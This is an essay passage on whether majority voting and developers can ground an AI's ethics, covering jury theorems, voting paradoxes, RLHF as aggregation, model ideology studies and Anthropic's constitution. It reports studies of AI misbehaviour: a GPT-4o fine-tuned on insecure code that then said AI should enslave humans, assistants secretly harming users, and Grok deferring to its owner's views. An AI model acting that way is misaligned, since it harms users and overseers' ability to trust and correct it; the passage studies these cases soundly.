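The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and each person has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others. If p is more than 1/2, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If p is less than 1/2, the majority's chance approaches zero.

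With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so its chance of being right is

Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), adding up the terms from k = 51 to k = 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The majority is right 97.9% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time if each voter is right 40% of the time.

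The hospital would need to know which of these situations it was in, and the vote wouldn't reveal it. We should expect a split of about 61 to 40 whether voters are right 60% or 40% of the time, but the majority would favour the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. With factual questions, we can check how reliable people are by comparing their earlier answers with what turned out to be true. To do the same with moral questions, we would need some other way to find out which answers were right. Seth Baum makes a similar point about the "wisdom of the crowd" in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The claim that crowds reach better moral views needs a standard of better that doesn't come from the crowd, since otherwise it means only that the crowd agrees with itself.

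Someone who already has reason to think that people are usually right about a moral question can still treat a large majority as evidence. Most of us do this when we find that nearly everyone disagrees with us. But the strength of the evidence also depends on whether people formed their views independently. If 101 people all take their opinion from the same newspaper column, their majority is only as reliable as the columnist.

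Shared prejudices can do similar damage even if voters don't copy each other. Suppose that 80% of the hospital's cases are straightforward, and each voter gets them right 70% of the time. In the other 20%, a shared prejudice misleads people, and each voter is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%), as before. But the majority is right in almost all of the straightforward cases and wrong in almost all of the others, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 97.9%. Asking a million more people wouldn't help, because they would be wrong about the same cases.

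Averaging the weights of 1.3 million Moral Machine voters removes random mistakes very well but leaves any shared ones in place. A large crowd is more useful if its members know different things. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that diverse participants make it less likely that something important gets missed. A dialysis patient might point out that years of waiting are harder than the survival data suggest. Her point could improve the decision even if everyone else outvoted her, as long as somebody listened to it.

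### Three judges and a contradiction

A majority can also contradict itself, even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose the younger patient complains that the hospital wronged her by giving the kidney to somebody else. Three judges agree that it wronged her if, and only if, it had promised her the kidney and had no good reason to break the promise. They vote like this:

| | Did it promise her the kidney? | Did it lack a good reason to break the promise? | Did it wrong her? |
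|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The court will decide that the hospital wronged her if it votes on the two premises and then applies logic, but it will decide the opposite if it votes only on the conclusion. In the same way, a machine could take each moral premise from a majority vote, apply logic correctly, and reach a conclusion that most of the voters reject.

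In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting rule won't solve the problem in general. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers to questions connected like these if it must accept any consistent opinions that people hold, count everyone equally, and decide each statement in the same way from people's opinions on that statement alone. The court could vote only on the premises, which would let it give reasons for its verdict. But it would have to make that choice before the vote, and if the judges already knew each other's opinions, they would in effect be choosing the verdict.

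### Strong views and large groups

Noothigattu's system avoids contradictions of this kind by averaging weights, so that one formula decides every case. Averages have a different problem. Suppose 60% of people slightly favour the younger of two patients and give youth a weight of +0.2, while the other 40% strongly favour the older one and give it a weight of −1. The average is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.28

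The computer would favour the older patient, although most people would choose the younger one. This might be reasonable if the 40% really have more at stake. But suppose they exaggerated, and their true weight was only −0.2. Honest answers would have averaged +0.04, so the exaggeration changed the result.

People in the Moral Machine made choices and didn't state their weights, so they couldn't just write down a bigger number. But a large weight in Noothigattu's model mostly means that a person chooses very consistently. Someone who always saves the young, whatever else is at stake, will therefore tend to pull the average further than someone who weighs several considerations and sometimes hesitates. It is hard to see why single-minded people should have more influence.

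We could stop this by giving every voter's list of weights the same overall size, so that only the balance between the weights matters. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study this version with two groups whose members agree among themselves, and find that the danger now comes from the larger group. Suppose 60% of voters care only about waiting time and 40% care only about survival. With waiting time first, the groups' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average across voters is (0.6, 0.4). If every combination of differences between patients is equally likely, the minority gets its way in about 37% of the cases where the groups disagree, which is less than its 40% share of the voters.

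The minority does worse as the groups' views move further apart. If its weights were (−0.87, 0.5), so that it counted a long wait against a patient, it would win only about 26% of disputed cases despite having 40% of the votes.

This assumes that people report their preferences honestly. In the original example, the majority could pretend to dislike long survival and report (0.75, −0.67) instead of (1, 0). The average would then be about (0.45, 0), which gives survival no weight, and the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find such a report, whatever the minority says. So if the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. No such point exists if the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed.

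The two-group model is much simpler than a real population, and ordinary voters would rarely know enough about other people's answers to manipulate the average this precisely. An organised campaign might still manipulate it, though less precisely.

Using the median instead of the average removes one incentive to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves a rating of 3 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 would pull the average down from 5 to 4 but leave the median at 6. With Feffer's two groups, however, the median of each weight is always the majority's, so the minority would never win, even if everyone were honest.

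Feffer and his co-authors also consider choosing one voter at random and following that person's views. A 40% minority would prevail in 40% of disputed cases, and voters would have no reason to lie about their views. But two identical pairs of patients could get different decisions because the computer had drawn different voters. Many people would find that hard to accept when lives depend on it, although others might think a lottery fairer than a vote that the same group always wins.

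### Choices that come before the vote

Seth Baum argues that anyone who bases a machine's ethics on people's views must first make three choices, none of them purely technical, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

Standing is about whose views count. Baum points out that leaving out children under 15 would exclude about a quarter of the world's people. Future generations and animals can't vote. In the OPTN exercise on kidney priorities, transplant professionals far outnumbered patients. Giving patients half the total weight might have changed the priorities without anyone changing their mind.

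Measurement concerns how to find out what people think. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would use more energy than one that followed her views on how people ought to drive, and it is unclear which shows her real values. Measurements can also differ greatly. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses compared with present ones. The rates ranged from −6%, which means that the future matters more than the present, to infinity, which means that it doesn't matter at all. Some researchers would prefer to measure what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. But that requires a view about which changes to a person's thinking count as improvements.

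Aggregation is about how to combine the results. Conitzer and his co-authors give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose the options are policies for allocating kidneys:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots elect a different policy under each of three voting rules. The Borda count, a common rule, gives a policy two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 20 points, B gets 24 and C gets 25, so C wins. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule compares the policies in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle like the one the hospital committee's two rules produced. The rule discards the narrowest of these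 victories, A's over B, so B wins.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for ranking three or more options, however well designed, must give up something attractive. We might want a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, to put A above B whenever everyone does, and to decide between A and B without looking at how people rank other options. The only rules that meet all three conditions make one person a dictator. Most voting theorists respond by letting other options affect the comparison between A and B, but the theorem doesn't determine how they should.

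Baum concludes that designers can't avoid these choices by telling a machine to work them out from what people think, because they would still have to specify whom it asks and how it combines the answers. Societies have also had to decide whose views count. Baum notes that women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik develop this into a more general argument that combining people's opinions only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, where they are often harder to see. In one of their examples, a program must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Suppose that protecting children counts against leaving it up, while public access and historical memory count in favour. The program may leave the photograph up if the rule requires at least two considerations in favour, but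 not if a single consideration against is enough for a veto. Even if a vote had settled which considerations matter, somebody would still have to choose between these rules.

They also argue that some matters should not go to a vote. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that individuals should have the final say over certain decisions, and showed that even this modest liberty can conflict with other reasonable conditions on collective choice. If the younger patient refuses a transplant because of her religion, the views of 1.3 million other people shouldn't override her. MedEthEx reached the same answer from its premise about autonomy, and anyone who exempts her refusal from the vote relies on a similar premise.

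Both arguments refute the idea that a vote lets designers stay neutral. But moving a moral choice to the design of the vote can still be worthwhile, because people who disagree about whether waiting time matters more than survival may agree that patients should have a say, the rules should be public and nobody should vote twice. Seth Baum accepts that using people's views can reduce how much designers impose their own. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting either, but ask designers to state and defend the moral choices it involves.

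### Voting as a source of authority

The hospital can't wait for philosophers to agree, because the kidney will soon be unusable. Somebody has to decide, and the patient who loses will want to know why that person's opinion should prevail. The hospital could tell her that she had an equal say in making the rules and that it applied them to her as it would to anyone. She could accept that answer while still thinking the rules are wrong, whereas "our values are correct" is a poor answer to someone who sincerely disagrees.

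The best argument for voting seems to me to be that it is fair, which doesn't require the majority to be right. Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled way of combining opinions to be fairer, more accurate about facts and more widely supported. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) give a more philosophical version of the argument in *A Matter of Principle?*. They reject the common proposals that AI systems should follow people's intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these proposals are incomplete and have the wrong kind of justification for societies in which people disagree about values. They argue that AI systems should instead follow principles produced by fair processes, because such principles are easier to justify publicly to the people affected.

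A fair process could involve more than a simple majority vote, such as discussion, elected representatives, protection for minorities and a right of appeal. Its authority also has limits. A vote among the hospital's patients gives the hospital no authority over patients elsewhere, and an online game with a million volunteers gives carmakers no authority over pedestrians who never played it. Even a perfectly run vote could not authorise the hospital to refuse kidneys to Roma patients. Explaining why requires moral premises about equality that limit what a vote can authorise, so even the argument from authority can't get all its premises from voting.

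In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov examine three ways developers now shape the values of AI systems: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written lists of principles. They argue that none of these justifies a system's answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree, because none provides enough reason to think the answers are correct or enough political legitimacy.

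Training on human feedback is a good example because it involves something like an election, though it isn't presented as one. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The usual method assumes that all the comparisons reflect a single underlying standard, so it treats disagreement as noise. According to Conitzer and colleagues, some common versions implicitly use the Borda count. The result of that voting rule can change if someone adds a near-copy of one of the options, and near-copies are common among a chatbot's possible answers.

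Some researchers suggest asking a group of people to rank each set of answers and combining the rankings by an explicit rule before training begins. Another proposal is to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. People would still disagree about which rule to use, but critics could see the rule and object to it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes conditions under which current training methods provably violate standard requirements for fair voting.

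In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers removed some proposals, including hateful ones, before the vote, which is the sort of prior moral judgement that Génova and his co-authors describe. The voters fell into two broad groups, and the organisers looked for principles that both supported. They left out some that divided the groups, such as whether the common good should come before individual rights. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves the machine without an agreed premise on questions that divide people. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and found that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles, and was about as capable.

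OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge how its models should respond to sensitive requests, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how the models should behave. The answers mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some of the suggested changes and rejected or postponed others. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

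A company can learn from these exercises that it has overlooked something, or that its views are unusual. But they are consultations, and the companies kept the power to decide. The main reason for the losing side to accept a fair vote is that its votes could have changed the result. A participant whose view OpenAI rejected lacked that reason, because they had no vote on the decision.

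## Are a machine's ethics only the ethics of its programmer?

It is natural to think that a language model's ethics are just those of the company that writes its principles, trains it on them and keeps the power to change them. People made similar claims about machines a century before anyone built an electronic computer.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To prevent exaggerated ideas about its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

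Lovelace thought the engine could produce answers that people didn't already know. Astronomers had published about 295 numbers describing disturbances in the moon's motion, but only 101 matched exactly, and they disagreed about whether 14 were positive or negative. She expected the engine to eliminate calculation errors like these. She also thought people could invent formulas at random and let the engine find results nobody would have thought of, though she considered this little more than a "philosophical amusement". So even in her view, a machine could correct its makers' reasoning, provided they had told it how to reason.

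Turing (1950) thought that Lovelace had no reason to believe a machine could originate anything, but that this didn't show that no machine could. He said that machines often surprised him. He had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a new number. He argued that people who deny that machines can surprise us forget that we don't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as we learn it. He added that nobody can be sure their own original work didn't grow from what they were taught.

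Turing also proposed a machine that would do more than follow instructions. Engineers could program something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. It could also take orders. If it had stored as facts that its teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything its teacher says is true, it would derive the command to do its homework. It would then do the homework, because it would be built to carry out any command that it classed as well established.

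Poincaré had argued that no collection of facts yields a command. Turing's machine does its homework when told to because an engineer has built in the step from the fact that the teacher has given an instruction to carrying it out. The engineer supplies something that works like a moral premise, "obey your teacher", and the teacher, who may be somebody else, supplies everything that follows from it. Turing expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine. He also explained how a machine's rules can change if they completely determine what it does. The rules for learning stay the same, and the rules the machine learns are more temporary. He compared this with the United States Constitution, under which the laws can change.

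The disagreement became public in the journal *Science* in 1960. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program that could learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, and its opponents found its strategy original.

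Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did. But machines work faster than people, so they might understand it too late. If an owner programs a bottle factory to maximise production, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he realises he should have stopped it. A machine that learns to fight from war games could win on points while destroying its own country, if the scoring doesn't reflect the country's interests. Wiener wrote that before we start a machine we can't interrupt, we should make sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

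Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from the programmer's by following rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise would have to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

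Samuel had reported that his program needed only 8 or 10 hours to learn to play better than he did, starting from the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose proper weights nobody knew. This didn't change his mind about Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel comments approvingly on another of Wiener's papers but regrets Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

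Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than it seems. Samuel gave his program the aim of winning at checkers, and the program found weights that he didn't know. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory also set its aim. Samuel was right that the aim comes from a person, but as Wiener correctly pointed out, this doesn't guarantee a result that person would want.

### Where the values come from

The claim that a machine's ethics are "only" its programmer's could mean that the machine's values came from the programmer, that they match the programmer's values, or that they belong to the programmer and not to the machine, as the opinions in a letter belong to its writer and not to the paper. One of these can be true without the others. A woman may get her politics from her father and hold them as her own, and a student may copy a teacher's views so badly that the teacher disowns them.

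The claim about origin should be easiest to defend for a rule that somebody writes by hand. Suppose the hospital's programmer types in the American rule for allocating the longest-lasting kidneys. All the values in the program came from the people who made the rule, and the programmer may think it unfair. So even for the simplest machine, "programmer" has to mean everyone who decided what the machine should do.

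When a program learns its rule from examples, many of its values come from the people who judged those examples, such as the ethicists who labelled MedEthEx's. But MedEthEx's two guesses came from a preference for short rules, which its programmers had built in for reasons unrelated to medicine.

A language model's ethics have many more sources than its programmer. The model first learns from text written by millions of people who disagree about almost everything, and it can learn to continue a sermon, a court judgment or a racist rant. The developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, which may use written principles, examples of good answers, and ratings from hired workers who had no part in designing the model.

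Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, traces the geopolitical bias of language models to post-training, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If this is right, developers influence this kind of bias more than we might expect, given how much of the training text other people wrote. But post-training works on patterns that the model has already learned from that text. Similarly, the editor of a poetry anthology may not have written any of the poems, but a different editor could have made a book with the opposite outlook from the same library.

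### How a rule can depart from everyone who made it

Values can come from people and still not match what any of them believe. A hand-written rule can depart from its authors' beliefs in cases nobody considered, as the hospital committee found when its two sensible rules ranked three patients in a circle, so that none came first.

A learned rule can depart from its makers more quietly. Suppose the hospital trains a program on its doctors' past decisions, and the doctors always chose whoever had waited longer. The program considers two features of each patient, the number of years waited and the number of letters in the file. In the old records, every patient had exactly one letter for each year of waiting. The program gives each patient a score:

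score = a × years + b × letters

The doctors' own rule corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. But because the two features were always equal, a = 0 and b = 1 fit the records just as well, and so do a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Many learning methods break such ties by using the weights with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 1 for each of the first two options and 0.5 for the third, so the program ends up with equal weights.

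Now it has to rank the hospital's two patients. The younger has waited seven years longer, but she recently changed hospitals and has only one letter in her new file. The older has ten, because of a dispute about a bill. The difference between her score and his is

0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = −1

so the kidney goes to the older patient. No doctor ever thought that letters should count, and neither did the programmer.

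Samuel could call this a subsidiary intention, which the program derived from the programmer's aim by following the programmer's rules. That correctly describes where the mistake came from, but it would be strange to call the mistake the programmer's intention when the programmer would be horrified to learn about it. "Put in" can mean that somebody caused a result or that somebody wanted it, and Samuel's slogan is convincing only in the first sense.

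### Do language models share their makers' opinions?

We can compare what language models write with what we know about the people who made them. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supported. They began with a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for environmentalism or opposition to the European Union, to calculate how favourably a model described the people with each tag.

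The models differed by region. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, peace and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders, and the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

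Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive views, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to China and Russia, and Alibaba's to Europe and the United States. The study appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

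The title claims somewhat more than the experiment can show. Buyl and colleagues measured the models' opinions but not the creators', so they inferred the match from what people generally believe about each company and country. Some of their results don't fit those beliefs very well, such as the finding that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok. They also didn't try to identify causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they train their models.

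The effect of language makes it hard to claim that a model's views simply match its makers'. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, and people it described in Russian tended to get better marks if they were critical of the West. The makers' politics don't change with the language of the prompt, so a model that matches them in one language can't match them equally well in all the others. Buyl and colleagues still have good evidence that it matters who makes a model, because the regional differences were too large and too systematic to be accidents. But their results fit the claim that makers influence a model's views better than the claim that the views are the same.

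In July 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as abortion, immigration or the war in Gaza. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its displayed reasoning included a search for what Musk had written on the subject. Willison found nothing telling it to do this in the standing instructions that Grok revealed to him. He suspected that it did so because it had inferred that xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it took a different approach.

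xAI gave much the same explanation. The model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked for the opinions of its company or owner. xAI responded by instructing Grok to rely on its own independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If the explanation is right, nobody had put Musk's opinions into the model to produce these answers. It was looking them up, much as a nervous new employee might check what the boss thinks. Musk had complained in public only a month earlier that Grok was repeating what the mainstream media said, so the model's answers had not matched his opinions reliably before then either.

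### Preferences that nobody asked for

Developers may also find that a model has preferences they never specified. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then gave each outcome a score that predicted the choices, using a statistical model much like the one Noothigattu's team used for human voters. A single set of scores fitted the choices of more capable language models better, which suggests that those choices were more consistent.

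Some of the scores were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this rate from many separate comparisons, not from any statement by the model. It is very hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted this preference. If the preference was real, the model's ethics clearly differed from its programmers'.

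Whether it was real depends partly on how stable such preferences are. Suppose a model picks whichever patient comes first in the question 90% of the time. If we always list the younger patient first, the model will appear to care a great deal about youth. If we use both orders equally often, it will pick the younger patient 50% of the time and the apparent preference will disappear. Averaging over both orders solves that problem, but other details of the question can matter too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences of leading models varied greatly with the format of the question. Buyl and colleagues avoided direct questions about opinions for the same reason. Forced choices, like those in the Moral Machine, also give somebody who thinks that nationality is irrelevant no way to say so.

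If a model's preference disappears when we rephrase the question, that preference is weak evidence that the model has values nobody specified. The instability also gives us a reason to doubt that the model reliably holds its developer's values. An engineer who believes that all lives count equally would not switch to favouring one nationality because of how a question was laid out.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a larger effect by changing what a model learned. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't warn the user, then asked it about other subjects. On a selected set of questions, the model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI systems should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions.

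The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the users had asked for it for a computer security class. This model did not become hostile, so the code alone didn't cause the change. The other model probably became hostile because its examples implied an assistant that would secretly harm its users. The researchers had supplied only the insecure code, while the millions of people who wrote the model's original training text had described many people who would do such a thing, and what else they would do.

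This is close to what Wiener feared, since people deliberately taught a machine one narrow habit and its behaviour changed much more broadly, in ways their examples had never mentioned. The model answered most of the questions normally, so the result doesn't show that it had adopted a settled hostile morality. But even a developer who reads every example in a training set can't assume that the model will learn only what the examples are about.

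### Anthropic's constitution

A programmer could also want the machine's ethics to differ from their own. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited "by Anthropic's flaws and mistakes", or by those of Claude's time and place. It describes the human record of history, culture and philosophy as a much better source of ethics than anything the company could write. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use argument to help them see further too.

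This aim came from Anthropic, so we might say that a model that no longer shared Anthropic's mistakes would still have only Anthropic's ethics. Suppose the hospital's programmer believes that only years of survival count, but knows she could be wrong. She builds a machine to look for the best view, and it concludes that waiting time matters as well. The machine now disagrees with her about how to allocate kidneys, though it has done what she wanted.

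The machine shares its programmer's belief about how to settle moral questions but rejects her belief about kidneys. This description is more informative than saying that its ethics match hers because she approved of the search. By that standard, its ethics would have matched hers whatever it concluded, even that only survival counts, so we couldn't learn what the machine believes from knowing that they match. We already talk about people this way. If a teacher wants her students to think for themselves, we don't attribute all their views to her.

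A model may struggle to recognise its makers' mistakes because it has to judge them by standards it acquired in training. If the same mistake has distorted those standards, the model may find nothing wrong. For a similar reason, Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's agreement with its constitution, which Claude is trained on, as strong evidence that the constitution is right. The other sources of a model's values may help. A model that has read what abolitionists, dialysis patients and critics of technology companies wrote has some material for criticising its developer, just as a child who reads widely has some for criticising her parents.

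The constitution also limits what Claude may do about a disagreement. Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its broader ethical judgement for now, and lists some things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for them. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it should not deceive the people who oversee it or resist their attempts to retrain it. So if Claude made a real moral discovery, the company could mistake it for a fault and train it out of the model.

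Wiener had seen a conflict of this kind in slavery, where owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful and also completely obedient. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Anthropic gives up some of each by allowing the model to think that its makers are wrong, but not to act to escape their control. The limit has a good reason, since a model that had gone wrong, like Betley's, might also think its makers' objections were mistaken. But the limit means that Anthropic's aim concerns what Claude believes and argues more than what it does, and stating the aim is not evidence that training has achieved it.

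### Could the values become the machine's own?

People's values have outside causes too. Turing traced an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. Nobody chooses their initial state, or much of their education. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that "everyone's character comes from somewhere." If values with outside causes couldn't be our own, none of us would have values of our own. So anyone who grants standing to a grown child but not to a machine needs a reason other than the outside origin of the machine's values.

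Developers have more control over a machine than parents have over a child. Unlike parents, they can more or less specify the initial state, raise a thousand copies and keep the one whose opinions they like best, or erase last week's lesson. Turing expected them to do so, and compared the experimenter's judgement of each child machine with natural selection. Children also have needs and wishes that don't come from their parents' teaching and often interfere with it.

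It isn't clear how much a developer's control over a model matters to whether the model's ethics are its own. Suppose parents had the same control over their daughter and used it to make her a kind and thoughtful adult. Some philosophers think that the way she acquired her kindness would keep it from really being hers. Others follow Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that it depends on whether a person, on reflection, wants to be moved by the desires that move her. On his view, the kindness could be hers whatever its history. Critics reply that the parents could have instilled her approval along with her kindness. Anthropic's position is closer to Frankfurt's, since it hopes that Claude's actions can express values that Claude endorses. However, Anthropic also put a good deal of effort into producing that endorsement.

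Other people deny that machines could have values of their own at all. The philosopher Vincent Müller, writing for AI4Europe (2021), considers a self-driving car with this rule:

If H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1

A car and a toaster can follow the same rule. For the car, H stands for a human on the road, M for movement and B for braking, and the rule seems to express an obligation not to hit people. For the toaster, H means that somebody has pressed the button, M that the toast has reached the maximum heat, and B that the coils are on. The toaster has no obligation to avoid burning the toast, and Müller thinks the car has no obligations either. An agent with obligations must know what it is doing and be able to do otherwise. He concludes that all that remains of machine ethics is the duty of the people who make machines to make good ones.

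The example shows that the hospital's survival formula has no values of its own, and that describing a rule in moral terms isn't enough to make it a moral commitment. It is weaker as an argument about every possible machine, because a similar rule could also describe a single nerve cell, and it doesn't follow that people have no obligations. Müller rightly warns against assuming that a system is like us because it behaves like us, but a system that differs from us in some ways could still be like us in the way that matters.

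In *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, Stahl tries to identify what machines lack as moral agents. If somebody pushes an old lady off the pavement, we can't judge the act without knowing whether he was saving her from a reckless skater, doing what she had asked or trying to kill her. Any situation contains endlessly many facts, and no algorithm determines in advance which are relevant. Stahl argues that people can pick out the relevant facts because they share a life with others, and that computers process data without grasping what it means. People become moral agents by growing up in a society, and a machine would have to go through something similar. It would probably need a body, emotions and the ability to learn.

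Writing in 2004, Stahl thought it unlikely that a computer would soon pass a "moral Turing test", in which people question a human and a machine about morality and try to tell them apart, but he didn't claim it was impossible. Language models can now discuss the old lady and ask about the skater, whatever the quality of their reasoning, which weakens his argument that computers can't tell which facts are relevant. It doesn't refute his claim that moral agency requires a shared life, since a model could have learned what matters to people from their writing without anything mattering to it. But he also conceded that if a machine learned to take part in human conversation generally, there would be no good reason to expect it to fail when the subject was morality.

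Samuel's argument about the will assumes more than Stahl's. He offered a choice between believing in magic and believing that people are as mechanical as machines, and he expected his readers to reject both. But we can believe both that people's brains obey the laws of nature and that people have a will. This sort of argument conflates rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, which Turing had distinguished. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Nobody lives by a complete set of rules of conduct, but our behaviour may still follow laws. If it does, and our values are still our own, then we can't conclude that a machine's values aren't its own just because its behaviour follows laws.

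The claim that a machine can't make its values its own therefore relies on two further assumptions. The first is that ownership requires something in particular, which might be a conscious point of view, a life among other people, the power to do otherwise, or approval on reflection. The second is that machines lack it. The survival formula has no conscious point of view, life among other people, or capacity for reflective approval, and nobody thinks a formula has the power to do otherwise in the relevant sense. For language models, the answer depends on the requirement. If ownership requires consciousness, we don't know whether a model could meet the requirement, because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

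If approval on reflection is enough, experiments can provide some evidence, and so far the results are mixed. A value that really belonged to a model should survive a change of language or question format, and should be hard to remove by training the model on a few thousand examples of bad code. Many of the preferences researchers have measured fail such tests. A model that searches for its owner's opinion when asked for its own does not seem to have one on that subject. But people's values aren't perfectly stable either. Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more willing to push one man to his death to save five if they read the dilemma in a foreign language. We don't usually conclude that those people have no values of their own, though we may trust their answers to that question a little less.

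Müller's conclusion about the makers' duty doesn't depend on any of this. People can be responsible for values they don't share and never wanted, as a factory owner can be responsible for pollution nobody intended. If the hospital's program passed over the younger patient because her file had too few letters in it, the hospital would owe her an explanation, and it wouldn't be enough to say that nobody there believes letters matter.

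## How good are the moral judgements of today's language models?

In 2021, researchers in Seattle put a language model called Delphi online, and the public sent it more than four million queries about right and wrong. The researchers had trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi's answers often changed sensibly when the situation changed slightly. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It rated mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but not for someone who lived in the middle of nowhere.

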